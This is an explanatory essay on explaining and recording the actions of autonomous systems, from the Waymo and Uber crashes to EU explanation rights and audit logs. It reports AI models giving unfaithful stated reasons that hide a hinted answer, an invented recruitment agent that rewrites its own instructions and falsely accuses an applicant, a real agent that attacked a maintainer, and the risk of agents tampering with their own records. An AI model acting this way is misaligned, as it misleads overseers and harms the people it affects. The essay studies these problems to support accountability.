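On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy, a software update, had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also assess what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents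 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The fault was widespread for only about two months before Waymo finished the update, while the period afterwards could include up to a year of incidents, so most incidents could fall after the update even if the weekly rate dropped sharply. Waymo's record of no citations covers the summer, when most schools are closed, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket. The useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in 2025 how often each car had encountered one, but the total number of incidents in its public summary is confidential, Bot Mutiny notes, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

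### How a fleet multiplies a fault and its correction

A rare fault can produce several incidents before anyone corrects it, because every car in a fleet has it. The figures in this example are invented, except for the number of vehicles. Suppose that each of 2,895 cars meets one stopped school bus a day, that the software fails in one encounter in 10,000, and that the company needs 14 days to deliver a fix:

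2,895 cars × 1 encounter a day × 1/10,000 × 14 days ≈ 4 events

If the failures are independent, the chance of having none in those two weeks is e⁻⁴·⁰⁵, or less than 2%. A single driver with the same failure rate would pass a bus illegally about once in 27 years.

Keeping the cars away from school buses after two days would reduce the expected number of events from four to about 0.6, even if the engineers still did not know the cause. This is the best argument for what Austin demanded. The argument against it is that many passengers would travel with human drivers instead, who have more injury crashes than Waymo's cars. A suspension limited to the school run, or to streets with bus stops, would give up less of that safety benefit.

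One update can also correct every car in a fleet. Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles in less than two weeks. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that nearly 3,800 vehicles received an interim remedy for the flooding fault without the usual notices to owners, because Waymo owns them all. Five human drivers also passed the Austin bus on 12 January, and fining or retraining them would not change how anyone else drives.

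An update can spread a fault just as widely, as the August release did. Companies can limit this by updating a few cars first and watching them, but a small group may not reveal a rare fault in time. At the invented failure rate, the first 100 cars would average one failure about every 100 days.

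## Explaining why the machine acted as it did

Someone who asks why a machine acted as it did may want to know what happened, what inside the system produced it, what would have changed the outcome, or whether the action was justified. Waymo could correct its cars because its engineers had found out why the cars were driving past stopped school buses. A parent at the bus stop might instead have wanted to know why the company had released software that did this.

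In the school bus case, the first three answers are short. Cars passed stopped buses because the software calculated that a waiting car was in the way, and with the previous release they would probably have waited. Whether the conduct was justified depends on traffic law and on how carefully Waymo had tested the August release, and more detail about the software can't settle that.

| Who asks | What they most need to know |
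|---|---|
| An engineer | What inside the system produced the action, and which change would prevent it |
| An injured person | What happened, and whether anyone can justify it |
| A court | What happened, whether the harm would have occurred if the defendant had acted differently, and whether the defendant met the legal standard |
| A regulator | Whether other machines share the cause, and whether the company was right to put them into use |

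### The Tempe crash, second by second

The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is unusually well documented, mainly in the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's test car was driving itself at night, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Herzberg was crossing with her bicycle where there was no crosswalk.

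| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label the system gave her | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane | None |
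| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

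The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, so the sensors gave enough warning, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Herzberg was walking steadily across the lanes, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

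Uber had also written rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a very abrupt change in braking. Because the company worried about false alarms, the software waited one second before braking in an emergency. It then braked hard only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm, slowed gradually and left any further action to the operator. The preliminary report had put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and described emergency braking simply as switched off.

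Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking. Both were inactive whenever Uber's system drove, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

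Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to catch what the software missed. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of her time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last long glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no interaction for the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed a video streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

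The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a test that does not rank causes in this way. Something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Vasquez's inattention passes this test, and the software's discarding of Herzberg's earlier positions very probably does too.

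Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that Uber should share the blame because it had stopped putting two employees in each car. A timeline of events cannot settle whether the law put too much of the blame on the person nearest the crash, because that is a moral question.

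### What investigators could say about a learned driver

Much of this explanation consists of rules that people at Uber had written. Investigators could read that a new label erased the old positions, find out why Uber had added the one-second delay, and ask whether another rule would have been better. Uber later changed both rules.

The NTSB established that the system switched between the labels "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle", but the agency did not explain why, except to say that identifying objects is hard for any driving system. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may have looked unlike most of the examples the system had learned from, but this is a guess.

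That unexplained part would have been much larger if the car had used a fully learned driver, a single neural network that turns camera pictures directly into steering and braking. Investigators could still have established what happened from the speeds, the videos and the operator's glances. They could also have replayed the recorded scene with changes, such as removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk under Herzberg's feet. If the network braked in every replay with a crosswalk, the lack of one very likely mattered in the crash. But this would be a pattern in the network's behaviour that might not hold in replays nobody ran, and no engineer would have chosen it or could give a reason for it.

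Some researchers hope to produce the missing explanation separately from the system that acts. A project on automated driving described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* aims to derive explanations from models of the car and its surroundings. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the action. Explanations derived this way are faithful only as far as the models match the network that drives the car.

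With a learned driver, investigators could judge whether the conduct was justified almost as well as they did in Tempe. Uber's cars had driven the route there about 50,000 times. Operators had reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks, and Uber trained operators for this, but the software had no provision for jaywalkers. For a learned driver, investigators would ask whether the training data and tests had included such pedestrians and, if not, why the company thought the car was ready.

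### Counterfactual explanations

Replaying a scene with one detail altered is a way of finding a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the system to act otherwise. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants. Let f be the system, x the actual input and y′ the output the person wanted. The method searches for an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to x and produces y′:

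minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

In practice, a computer solves a looser version that penalises missing the wanted output:

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

It starts with a small penalty λ and increases it until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The system's weights stay fixed throughout. The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature usually varies:

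d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value. Suppose this gap is €10,000 for income and two years for time in a job. Earning €5,000 more is then a distance of 0.5, and staying four years longer is a distance of 2. If either change would get the loan approved, the method selects the higher income. Because it adds up absolute changes, the method also tends to change a few features rather than all of them slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

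The applicant doesn't need to understand the model, and the lender doesn't need to publish it. But the nearest change that would alter the decision may be one she can't make, so the paper suggests offering several counterfactuals. It also warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, although one that includes a change of race does show that the decision depended on it.

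Counterfactual explanations are harder to give for images, because the smallest change that makes an image classifier give a different answer is often a scatter of alterations too small to see. A company could truthfully tell an injured pedestrian that the car would have braked if a few hundred pixels had been slightly brighter, but that wouldn't help her understand why it didn't. An explanation of a car's behaviour has to describe an altered scene that could really occur.

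### When an update makes the explanation false

A counterfactual explanation needs a version number, because an update can make it false of the current system. Suppose version 1 of a driving system brakes when its confidence that somebody is in the road reaches 0.70. Before a crash, its confidence reached only 0.66, and the company explains that 0.72 would have made the car brake. Version 2 then raises the threshold to 0.75. The explanation is false of cars running version 2, but it is still true of the version that crashed, which is the one that concerns the injured person and the court. Outsiders can check the explanation later only if the company has kept that version. Retraining may also change the confidence that the network assigns to the same scene.

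In the Tempe investigation, NTSB asked what difference Uber's later changes would have made. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber responded by running the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018. That version correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is encouraging, but Uber had changed many things at once, so the result does not show which of the old rules mattered most.

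To find that out, investigators would have to change one rule at a time in the version that crashed. For the emergency rules, we can make a rough estimate from the recorded speeds. If the car had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, while keeping to Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 miles an hour, instead of 39. The one-second delay therefore probably mattered less than the failure to predict her path several seconds earlier.

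A loan applicant may spend a year acting on a counterfactual explanation and then find that the lender has retrained its model. According to *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), no counterfactual can remain valid under arbitrarily large changes to a model. The paper therefore defines robustness relative to a stated set of possible future models. A counterfactual is δ-robust if the probability that it still works on a model drawn at random from that set is at least δ.

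The choice of set matters a great deal. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared eight methods of producing counterfactuals, using data on breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. They trained five small neural networks on each dataset and made 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had slightly different weights, while others had new training data, a new design or a new random starting point.

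One method, APΔS, gives a statistical guarantee that its counterfactuals will remain valid after small changes to the weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a new starting point, which the guarantee does not cover. Small weight changes altered less than 1% of the networks' predictions, compared with about 5% for retraining on a resampled dataset, so the guarantee covered the mildest kind of update.

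Another method, RobX, moves each recommendation towards a point where the model's answer is stable. For every dataset and type of model change tested, an average of at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remained valid, but its recommendations required larger changes than those of the other methods. A lender using RobX might tell an applicant to earn considerably more than she currently needs to, so that the advice would still hold next year. The lender could instead avoid the need for a new method by promising to honour its original advice for a fixed period.

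Sometimes an explanation should stop applying when the system changes. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) raises the question of whether explanations should stay the same after a change or vary to reflect it. If a lender removes an unfair rule, for example, advice based on that rule should become obsolete. An agent that rewrites its own instructions presents a more basic difficulty, because nobody can list the versions it might become, and a value for δ means little without such a list.

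### Attributions and stated reasons

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One common method makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the outputs and fits a simple formula to them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* objects that the formula may be badly wrong for other inputs, and that its estimates of importance can vary widely even with a single variable.

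In the braking example, version 1 had a confidence of 0.66 and a threshold of 0.70. If an engineer varies the confidence by up to 0.02, the car never brakes, and confidence appears not to matter. If the engineer varies it by up to 0.10, the car sometimes brakes, and confidence appears to matter a lot. Both results are correct for the range tested. Attributions can help engineers decide where to look, but an injured person can't learn from them what would have prevented the crash.

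Some driving models, such as Wayve's LINGO-2, comment on their own driving in English. These comments are easy to understand, but they can easily be wrong. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 slowed slightly as it approached her, from about 45 to 43 miles an hour. If it had commented that it was slowing for a cyclist, that would have sounded right, but it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

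Investigators could check Vasquez's account of what she was doing against the tablet's log, but checking a model's stated reasons takes an experiment. Researchers have mostly run such experiments on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models usually chose that answer and gave reasons for it, though they would often have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

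In another kind of test, researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the written steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises this work and notes that the answer often stays the same.

However, a model's stated reasons do sometimes influence what it does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) relates the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. These findings cast doubt on the commentary that driving systems produce, because a network that can brake without generating text does not need the text to brake. Any explanation it generates after braking also cannot have caused the braking.

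Reading a model's internal activity might give a better account. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trace how ideas develop through a model's layers, put the trace into words and train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* questions a related technique that translates internal activity into text. Developers judge the translation by how well a program can reconstruct the activity from it, so the text may identify what is present in the model without explaining why that activity led to the answer.

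*Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when the situation changes. Predictions from the written transcript alone scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding interpretability tools did not improve predictions for Qwen3-8B, a small model. A model's written output can therefore be useful evidence about its behaviour, even when it is an unreliable account of its reasons.

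### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and a dispute over a mobile phone contract shows what it involves. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that implied very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had met its obligation.

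In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person facing an automated decision can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula or a description of every step is not enough. The firm also had to explain why the score it sent the woman in the case differed from the one behind the refusal.

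The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring that explanations be faithful. They also imply that a firm that has since retrained its model must describe the old one. But the court added that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true without revealing much about the procedure. National courts will have to decide how much more a person can demand.

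Firms can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. A firm that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against those of the person requesting it. The EU Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) lets people ask an organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 also covers decisions people make based on the system's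 output, such as when a recruiter rejects a candidate because of a low ranking.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only uses on the Act's high-risk list, except critical infrastructure. It is subject to exceptions in other laws and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed an explanation has to be for that.

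Neither right would be much help to someone hit by a driverless car. The AI Act leaves road vehicles mostly to other laws, and a failure to brake is hard to describe as a decision about a person based on her personal data. These rights suit applicants for loans and jobs, who can use an explanation to contest the result. They can also be slow to enforce. The Austrian customer won a final ruling more than five years before the EU court decided what the firm had to tell her.

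### Whether accountability needs an explanation

People often argue that nobody can be accountable for a machine whose actions nobody can explain. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) finds that theories of accountability share a core of "answerability", the need to explain or give an account. If accountability is answerability, the argument seems to hold.

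Strict liability requires a company to pay whether or not anyone proves fault, so the company can meet this duty without explaining the failure. Private settlements can also resolve a claim without an explanation. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The NTSB did not adopt its final report until 20 months after the crash, and federal law would have barred the family from using it as evidence in a claim for damages.

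Even strict liability requires some explanation of the machine's behaviour, because the injured person generally has to show that the machine caused the harm. This is easy when a car hits someone, but much harder when a person loses a job offer because a software agent passed on a false detail months ago and has since rewritten its notes.

A payment also doesn't show whether the next pedestrian is in danger. A company that expects to pay for every crash has a good reason to find the cause, but it can keep the answer to itself, even though a regulator needs it. More fundamentally, paying doesn't justify the company's conduct to anyone. Strict liability therefore shows that a company can compensate victims without explaining a crash, but not that it can be accountable without doing so.

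The original argument is still too demanding if it requires an account of the network's inner workings. Accountability depends mainly on whether the conduct was justified, and the people who built, tested and released the machine must answer that question. Uber could explain why it had introduced a one-second delay. The maker of a fully learned driving system may be unable to explain why its network didn't brake, but it can say which tests the network passed, which situations those tests left out, and who decided the tests were enough.

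## Records needed to reconstruct an action

A company can account for the tests its system passed only if it knows which version acted. Suppose a recruitment firm's software agent wrongly tells an employer that an applicant was once dismissed for fraud, and she loses the job offer. By the time she finds out four months later, the agent has changed its own instructions 15 times, and nobody has kept the version that wrote the report. The firm can run today's version on her application, but a correct result would reveal little about what happened when the report was written.

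Investigators can test the same version of a locked system months later. For a system that changes, they need a provenance record showing which version acted and what had changed in it. For each change, the record should include the time, the reason, the test it passed, and who or what made and approved it. To reconstruct a particular action, investigators also need records of the inputs the system received, its decisions, its actions and any human intervention.

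### One missing entry at a time

This invented log covers the applicant's case. The last column gives the question that nobody could answer if the entry were missing.

| Date | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | The agent adds an instruction: "If a former employer does not reply within two days, search the web." Reason: 14 overdue checks | Who wrote the rule, and why? |
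| 3 March, 09:12 | An automatic gate replays five old checks, all of which finish on time, and approves the change. Version 41 becomes version 42 | Did anyone test the rule for accuracy as well as speed? |
| 9 March, 14:02 | Input: no reply from the former employer; a news story about a fraudster with the applicant's name | Was the source wrong, or did the agent misread it? |
| 9 March, 14:03 | Decision: version 42 treats the story as being about the applicant and cites the new instruction | Which version should investigators rerun? |
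| 9 March, 14:05 | Action: the agent sends the employer its report | Did the false statement come from this agent at all? |
| 9 March, 16:30 | A recruiter opens the report for eight seconds and marks it "checked" | Did a person have a chance to correct it? |
| 20 April, 11:00 | The agent deletes the instruction. Version 47 becomes version 48 | Why does today's version behave differently? |

After a software agent published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer, undated edits to its instructions made it hard to tell which lines the agent had written itself.

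A version number is useful only if it covers everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests combining fingerprints of the agent's instructions, tools and memory with the identifier of its model. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the string. The paper also proposes tying the agent's permissions to this combination, so that any change cancels them until somebody authorises the agent again. Fingerprints can only identify a version, so to restore it the firm must also keep the files. It may be unable to keep the model if another company hosts it.

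### What vehicles record

Many cars already have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed from just before and during a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) requires the recorder to record an event when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an air bag or a pedestrian-protection device such as a pop-up bonnet activates. It must have room for at least three events. New events may overwrite old ones, except after more serious crashes.

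A car can injure a pedestrian without reaching that speed threshold. If a 1,800-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram person at 40 km/h, and the two then move together, the car slows by only

40 × 75 / (1,800 + 75) = 1.6 km/h

Braking won't start a recording either, because the threshold, a speed change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds, is about 15 metres per second squared, roughly one and a half times the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage. The regulation also leaves the car's identity, its location, and the date and time out of the record. Investigators therefore have to use other evidence to find out which software the car was running.

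Automated vehicles need a broader record, partly because there may be no other witness to a collision, as *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (SAE International, 2021) notes. The UN calls this record the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes it as a time-stamped list of events: when the automated system was in control, when it asked a person to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or suffered a severe failure. A collision or similar event also triggers more detailed recording, and the design covers collisions with pedestrians and cyclists that an ordinary recorder may miss. According to UNECE, the UN's vehicle experts agreed that the main purposes are to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was driving, but accepted that people might also use the data to settle liability.

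The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles make data storage compulsory. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) dates the rules to 24 June. While preparing them, a UNECE working group agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, that period would have covered everything from the moment the software first classified Elaine Herzberg. It would not cover the installation of an update weeks before an event, which is how Waymo's school-bus fault began.

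To trace such a fault, investigators have to link the event to a software version. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), on automated lane keeping, defines an identification number for the software relevant to a car's approval, so two cars could share this number and still differ in other software. The manufacturer's own files contain the history of each change, because Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to document what an update is for, which systems it may affect and whether it passed their tests. These records could answer most of the questions in the invented log, if investigators can get both.

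### Logs under the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems such as recruitment software will have to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and help them monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for software that identifies people from a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

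Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the system. Six months would be enough for the applicant who found out after four months, but not for a dispute as long as the Austrian one over a phone contract.

None of these three articles requires logs to include which version of a system acted, or who or what made a change and why. A provider could record every ranking its recruitment software produced and still be unable to restore the version that produced a particular one. These duties, like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, do not apply yet.

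### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it would record the robot's internal reasoning so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a less demanding draft standard. The black box must hold the names of the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. The robot's version number is optional, and so are all the fields for what the robot sensed, decided and did, including the reason for a decision. The box has only one record describing the robot, so after an update it would have no standard way to show which entries came from the old version. When the memory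 is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

The researchers have also tested the idea in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered suit that helped him lift boxes. He scuffled with a colleague, who fell, and later a box fell on the worker. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the participants and examined the log, which held 12 values for each second.

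The investigators explained the second accident with high confidence. Every reading had dropped to zero, so they concluded that the suit had lost power, which was what the organisers had arranged. They could not determine whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement from the suit at the time, but a fault had stopped the log from recording the worker's muscle sensors.

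The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of power loss, but also accepts that a broken recorder could produce them. It proposes a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. The investigators also found the muscle and control data hard to interpret, and wanted software that could plot or replay them. One staged accident can't show how often such a log would help, but in this one the log failed to record a reading the inquiry needed.

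### Audita and the division of causes

An ethical black box covers one robot, but that robot may work with systems from other suppliers. In a warehouse, for example, a planning program may direct a vehicle that hands crates to a robot arm, while a checking program has authority to stop them all. If the arm injures somebody, every supplier has a reason to blame the others. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to secure the evidence and calculate who contributed to the harm.

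Each participant, whether a program or a person, signs its messages with a secret digital key. A message contains the command, references to the earlier messages that prompted it, and the effect the sender intends. At regular intervals, a recorder computes one fingerprint from the latest messages and links it to the previous fingerprint. The vendor, operator, insurer and regulator hold copies of the fingerprints, so if somebody alters an old message, it no longer matches the fingerprint they hold.

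When an accident happens, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. If a safety lock blocked an order to the arm, that order drops out. Among the remaining commands, the program looks for a minimal set X that would have prevented the accident if it had been different, where necessary holding a set W of other events as they actually were. Each member of X receives a grade:

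ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in the two sets. Suppose two programs each ordered the arm to move, and either order was enough. Removing one would have changed nothing, so X contains both, W is empty, and each program gets ½. If the arm needed both orders, removing either would have prevented the injury, and each program gets 1. The grades need not add up to 1, so nobody can use them directly as shares of a compensation bill. Omissions can also receive a grade, for example when the checking program should have sent a stop command and did not.

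Audita then reruns the incident without the suspected cause, and reports it only if the risk of harm falls. It treats a participant as culpable only if that participant contributed to the harm and broke a duty registered beforehand.

Du and Chen tested the method on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with some planted errors, and on simulated accidents modelled on 42 public reports about robots. The table gives the average distance between the calculated responsibility and the correct answer, so lower is better.

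| Method | Mathematics teams | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| Averaging each participant's effect over many combinations (Shapley values) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Asking a language model to read the whole log and name the culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |

Du and Chen derived the correct answers from the same theory of causation that Audita applies, so Audita's perfect score shows only that the program carries out the theory properly. A court might divide responsibility differently. On the mathematics problems, Shapley values beat Audita when the team used the smallest model.

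The tests with no culprit and those with forged evidence are more informative. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, language models named someone every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". Audita never named anyone. Forged messages in an unsigned log caused an innocent participant to be blamed in all 450 trials, but forgery had no effect on the signed record.

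These guarantees rest on the assumptions that investigators can rerun every component exactly, that all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a key. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, Audita missed part of the responsibility but did not assign any to the wrong participant. On 184 logs that nobody could rerun, taken from another benchmark, a reduced version of Audita picked the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language models did.

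Exact reruns are especially hard for agents that modify themselves, because somebody must have saved the agent's memory and instructions as they were at the time. Audita also starts from a definite event, and Du and Chen exclude harm that builds up without one. A customer-service agent that grows slightly more generous with refunds each week might never trigger an analysis. Audita's verdicts also depend heavily on the registered duties. Changing only those duties altered whom it found culpable in about 70% of cases. Du and Chen have not yet tried the method on physical robots or commercial systems.

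### Changes in text and changes in weights

Old versions are much easier to keep and compare when the changes are in text or code. An ordinary comparison program would show the one line that differs between versions 41 and 42 of the recruitment agent. An engineer can read that line, delete it and run the agent again. Tayebati and colleagues built their update gate around this advantage. Their agents change only written rules, and for each rule the gate accepts, it records the test case, the measure and the improvement that justified it.

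Retraining a model with 7 billion weights may change nearly all of them slightly. A program can list every difference, but investigators can't tell from the list that the model now, for example, searches the web too readily. They have to run both versions on many cases and compare the behaviour, and they may miss a difference that appears only in cases they did not try.

The small add-on modules that Nguyen and colleagues found in robots are a partial solution. One common type represents a change to a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million numbers, as the product of two narrow grids that together contain about 65,000 numbers. Engineers can remove the module and see how the robot behaves without it, but its weights are no easier to interpret than other weights.

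Even a readable change can have effects that a reviewer would not expect, as SE-Agent's notes on software repair did.

### Objections to keeping so much

Detailed records contain information about people who have nothing to do with the dispute, such as pedestrians in a car's images or customers who wrote to an agent. Rules can limit what a system stores and who sees it. For example, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets people see on a car's display when someone switched automated driving on or off, but restricts access to the exact times to protect personal data. Removing the times would make it much harder to match an action to a version. For software agents, a better compromise is to keep the history of changes for years and delete the inputs sooner unless somebody complains. The first two entries in the invented log don't mention the applicant.

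Storage also costs money. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that requiring car companies to keep non-essential data could needlessly raise their cloud costs. This is a good argument against storing all of a fleet's video, and it is why Chen and Hynd separated the data investigators must have from the data that would only be helpful. The argument is much weaker against recording changes to text, because a thousand one-page edits take up about 3 megabytes. A copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes, but an agent whose model stays the same needs only one copy.

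A company that considers its instructions and tests trade secrets can keep the record private and still give it to a regulator or an accident investigator, and courts can order disclosure. The company could also publish a fingerprint of each version when it releases it. This would reveal nothing about the version's contents but would let an investigator confirm later that the company had handed over the right version. If the record stays private, the injured person would still have to rely on someone else's reading of it.

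The hardest problem is a system that can alter its own record. The draft ethical black box accepts data from the robot and sends nothing back, but its checksum guards only against accidental damage, since anyone who changed an entry could calculate a new checksum. A digital signature does not help if the agent's software holds the key. *Hearsay* (2026) counts a log as tamper-evident only if outsiders can check it against something the software did not write, such as a second recorder. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes a signed log of self-modifications that allows additions but no deletions, modelled on the public logs of website security certificates. These measures expose later tampering but do not ensure that entries are true when written, so if the agent gives a false reason for a change, the log will preserve it.

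### From a record to a cause

Even a complete and accurate log does not establish why something happened. The exoskeleton investigators thought they should have read the data before interviewing witnesses, but they also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

In the recruitment case, the agent added an instruction, cited it six days later and then made a false accusation. The instruction may not have caused the accusation, because version 41, which lacked it, might also have searched the web, and a language model's stated reason for a decision can be wrong. To find out, investigators would have to give versions 41 and 42 the same inputs, and repeat the test because a language model's answers vary. If version 42 accuses the applicant in 17 of 20 runs and version 41 in none, the new instruction almost certainly made the difference.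 If version 41 accuses her in 16, the fault is older than the instruction, which had little to do with the accusation.

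## Is anyone morally responsible when a learning machine does harm?

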